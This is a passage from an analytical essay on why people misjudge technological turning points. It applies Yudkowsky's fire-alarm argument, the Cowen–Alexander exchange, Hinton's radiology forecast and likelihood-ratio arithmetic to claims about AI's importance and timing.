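Almost none of the table is about how people live. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had none. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab also reported no widespread job losses, but an employment gap linked to AI had widened to 19% among young workers. Averages hid what happened in the cotton towns in the same way, though one weak spot in the job market is far from a change on the scale of Manchester's.

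### Yudkowsky and the missing fire alarm

People who think the world underrates AI often point to experts who failed to see an invention coming. The best-known such argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thought the students sitting with the actors were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it works because everyone hears it and knows the others have heard it, so nobody minds getting up to leave.

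"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicts that no event will make it common knowledge that AGI is near, for several reasons. Even leading inventors have thought their goal was decades away shortly before they reached it. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges from average knowledge. Researchers also judge by how hard the work feels with their current tools, which improve. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One named a test of understanding pronouns, and within months a new result came much closer to the score that panelist had thought out of reach.

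The historical examples in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* are all breakthroughs that experts failed to foresee. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and Enrico Fermi gave a chain reaction little chance in 1939. People remember these remarks because both men soon succeeded. The evidence is also retrospective, since Wright told the story in 1908 and Fermi's remark comes from Szilard's memoir. Such a list can show that even experts sometimes miss coming breakthroughs (poor recall), but not how often the breakthroughs they predict arrive (precision). In a 2017 MetaFilter discussion with the same title as the essay, one reader complained that AI had been ten years away for longer than he had been alive.

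Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. He granted that people also said "fifty years" when a breakthrough really was fifty years away, and concluded that a listener can learn very little from the statement. If experts say "far off" just as often when a breakthrough is near as when it is distant, the likelihood ratio is 1, and their doubts are no reason to relax or to expect AGI soon.

One part of Yudkowsky's prediction has held up. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, creating art and driving cars. AI has achieved them all without producing agreement that AGI is near. Another part looks doubtful. Yudkowsky thought embarrassment would keep people from calling AGI close until it was very near, but Hassabis now says in newspaper interviews that it is two to three years away. Either Yudkowsky overestimated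 the embarrassment or AGI is very near, and his essay gives no way to tell which.

### Cowen's uncertainty and Alexander's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen's remark that nobody foresaw the effects of printing comes from a March 2023 essay, reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023). Cowen argues, roughly, that most living Americans have known neither serious danger at home nor radical technological change, and so have lived in a bubble "outside of history" that AI will burst. He reasons that because nobody can predict the distant effects of such a technology, every specific scenario is unlikely, including human extinction. He concludes that staying put is not an option, so "we should take the plunge".

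The blogger Noah Smith objected the next day, in a message preserved on upcarta, that radical technological change had been going on for over a decade. If Smith is right, Cowen noticed it late.

Cowen ranks AI very highly while denying that anyone can foresee its results. This position is consistent, and the early history of printing gives it some support. But he departs from it when he says he expects the good to "considerably outweigh the bad". If nobody can foresee the results, he has no better basis for that forecast than the pessimists have for theirs.

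The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accused Tyler Cowen of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagined a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what the aliens wanted. He argued that listing a hundred possible motives, only one of them murder, would not make the chance of murder 1%, since anybody can make the list longer.

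He also showed that the base rate for extinction depends heavily on what AI is compared to. If AI is one of a hundred major inventions since farming, none of which killed everyone, the rate is about 0%. If it is a more intelligent successor to an existing species, he suggested, the rate is about 100%, because *Homo erectus* and similar species replaced their predecessors. He called trading such comparisons "reference class tennis" and put his own estimate of the chance of extinction at 33%.

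Alexander is right that failed foresight in the past does not make the future safe. His rule that a person with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50% is weaker, because it also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about a ball's colour would give red a probability of 50% if the options are "red" and "not red", but 33% if they are "red", "blue" and "neither".

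*Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* appeals instead to track records, arguing that the people who correctly predicted recent progress are the same ones who worry about controlling AI. Their record is relevant to whom to believe, and Todd's results strengthen the argument. But a forecaster who predicts test scores well may not predict catastrophes well, and nobody has a record on those.

### Arguments from false alarms

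Others dismiss present claims because earlier ones did not come true. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Radiologists are still in demand, and *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) uses his prediction to argue against what it calls AI doomerism.

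Hinton's forecast failed, which is a good reason to discount confident claims about particular jobs. But like the story about the Wrights, it is a single case that people picked because of how it ended, so it is weak evidence about AI as a whole. Hinton's error was also narrow. He overestimated how fast hospitals would replace doctors once software could do part of their work, which is the mistake Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

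Always expecting a false alarm is a very accurate policy, but it misses every real emergency. *Rock is Strong* discusses Alexander's example of a security guard at a pillow shop who checks whenever he hears a noise, always finds that it was the wind, and eventually stops checking. If he hears one noise a night for ten years and there is a single robbery, he will be right on more than 99.9% of nights but have a recall of zero, so the shop gains nothing by employing him.

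### A calculation with assumed numbers

How much should an announcement change anyone's mind? The posterior odds, meaning the odds after hearing it, equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. All the numbers in this table are assumptions, chosen to cover a range of opinions about whether AI is a turning point:

| Assumed probability beforehand | After an announcement with a ratio of 1.5 | After an announcement with a ratio of 10 |
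|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 10% | 14% | 53% |
| 30% | 39% | 81% |

The middle row, for example, starts with odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 9, or 14%, and multiplying by 10 gives 10 to 9, or 53%.

The starting figure of 1% might suit somebody who sees AI as one of many technologies that have made headlines, while somebody who compares it only with inventions that spread to most workplaces might start at 30%. A ratio of 1.5 suits a speaker who would probably have said the same thing anyway, and 10 suits one who rarely says such things and has no stake in it. Two reasonable people can therefore hear the same speech and end up at 1.5% and 81%. The American diplomats' labels had a ratio of about 43, but the diplomats were sorting cables, so there is no good reason to use that ratio here.

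The same arithmetic shows why past misses cannot settle whether people now exaggerate. Suppose that contemporaries announced only 20% of real turning points, missing four for every one they caught. If they also announced 2% of the changes that proved unimportant, their ratio is 20 divided by 2, or 10, and an announcement raises the chance that a change is a turning point from 10% to 53%. If they announced 20% of the unimportant changes, their ratio is 1, and the chance stays at 10%. The misses are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the false alarms, which people who collect stories of missed turning points leave out.

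Low recall weakens the evidence from silence. With the first set of figures, contemporaries said nothing about 80% of real turning points and 98% of other changes. Their silence would lower a 10% chance that a change is a turning point only to about 8%. If an investor or economist does not rank AI highly, that is therefore weak evidence against AI being a turning point, unless that person has a much better record than these contemporaries did.

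### Whether repeated claims add evidence

When ten people make the same announcement, multiplying the odds by the ratio ten times is correct only if the announcements are independent. With a ratio of 1.5, ten independent announcements would raise a 10% chance to about 86%. If nine of the speakers just repeated the first, the chance should rise only to 14%.

Present claims about AI are somewhere in between, and probably nearer the lower figure, because company leaders, journalists and forecasters look at the same test scores and charts. The economists all signed the same short text, so the list's growth from 200 names to almost 2,000 shows that many people found the text acceptable but does not make it ten times as convincing.

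Some signatories also have a stake in AI. CMS, a law firm that reviewed the statement, lists a co-founder of Anthropic, a former chief executive of Google and an economist who advises Anthropic among them. This doesn't make the statement false, but their signatures should count for less than Acemoglu's, because his earlier estimate gave him a reason not to sign.

The same problem affects statements that seem sincere because they appear to go against the speaker's interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was ahead in the race, was preparing to sell shares to the public and was boasting of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown may hurt the leader less than its rivals, and calling for one makes the product sound powerful.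 Amodei may well be sincere, as Karpf grants for the sake of argument, but outsiders can't learn much from a statement that could come from either sincerity or self-interest.

Doubters' judgments are not independent of one another either. Researchers who lived through earlier disappointments with AI, and readers who remember one failed forecast about radiologists, may all be repeating the same lesson, that AI has fallen short of predictions before.

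### How AI compares with the earlier cases

Each condition that helped or hindered recognition in the past could now mislead people in either direction, depending on who they are:

| Condition | Who may understate AI's importance | Who may overstate it |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | People who wait for national averages to change | People who expect society to change as fast as test scores |
| Visibility | People whose work AI has hardly touched | People who work with AI all day |
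| Secrecy | Outsiders who judge by the systems they can use | Readers who see only the results companies publish |
| Concepts | People who think of AI as one more app | People who count every use of software as AI |
| Incentives | Experts afraid of looking foolish | Company leaders, their investors and politicians |

AI is changing much faster than barley did during domestication. Amodei notes that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anyone who uses the models regularly can see this without measuring it, so programmers don't have the first farmers' excuse that the change was too slow to notice. People who follow the economy through official statistics may still have an excuse. Smith and Ricardo could not have found industrialization in the national average, and AI doesn't show up in today's output figures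 either. People inside the industry run the opposite risk of overestimating the change, because they see the fast part of it every day.

**Visibility.** ChatGPT demonstrated AI to the public, and about a million people signed up within five days of its release. But a program that can hold a conversation is much harder to interpret than a ruined city, and some users saw a toy while others saw the beginning of something enormous. How much people see of AI also depends on where they live and work, as was true of industrialization in Britain.

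AI development is far less secret than the Manhattan Project was, because anyone can use the products, but companies still know about their newest systems first. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer, and outsiders could check that only against what companies had released. This secrecy should make outsiders a little slow to recognize progress, which is what Todd found. It should not bias insiders either way, although they choose which results to announce.

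Darwin had no concept of a glacial valley when he walked through one. People judging AI have the opposite problem, because novelists and researchers had supplied concepts such as the thinking machine long before anybody could build one. These concepts make it easy to rank AI highly, but also to expect the wrong thing, as Wells did with his atomic bombs. The word "AI" adds confusion because it can cover so much. Karpf describes a journalist who tried to go 48 hours without AI and decided that he could not check his email, because the spam filter uses machine learning. Such a broad definition makes AI look more pervasive than the new systems are. Overall, the available concepts don't seem to bias judgments of AI's importance in a consistent direction.

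**Incentives.** People mostly gain money or votes by making large claims, as Hoover and Clinton did. Company leaders, investors who already own the shares and governments with a plan to promote have the most to gain this way. Academic experts may have more to fear from sounding excitable, if Yudkowsky read his silent panel correctly. Company leaders also have reasons to play AI down when regulators are listening. So far their forecasts for the next year or so have been close to the truth, but people can check those forecasts soon, which gives company leaders a reason to be careful that they don't have when they make claims about the next century.

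### Importance, consequences and timing

People arguing over whether AI is "overhyped" often confuse three errors. A person can be wrong about how much AI matters, what it will lead to, or when. Hinton was wrong about the timing, and perhaps about the outcome, but software does now help to read scans. The *Times* made a similar error of timing about the Atlantic cable.

Seen this way, the participants disagree less than they seem to. Hassabis and Narayanan both treat AI as at least comparable to electricity. They disagree about whether its main effects will take about ten years or several decades, and about whether AGI will bring something that electricity did not. An error about timing by either of them would not show that AI was unimportant. Karpf disagrees with both about AI's importance, or at least about the future that companies are promoting.

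The historical cases cast the most doubt on detailed forecasts about AI. Luther's circle, Engels and Cousins all recognized that something very large was happening, but they predicted outcomes that did not happen. They were not unusually foolish, and people now writing about AI are unlikely to do much better. People have also misjudged the relative importance of events, as with the Moon landing.

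Consequences are also the hardest part to score, because people can change them. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI is not fixed but depends on what developers and governments do. If they act on his warning and no disaster follows, the warning will look exactly like a false alarm in the records. Similarly, programmers spent years fixing computers that could not handle the change of date on 1 January 2000. Very little broke, and many people concluded that there had never been a problem.
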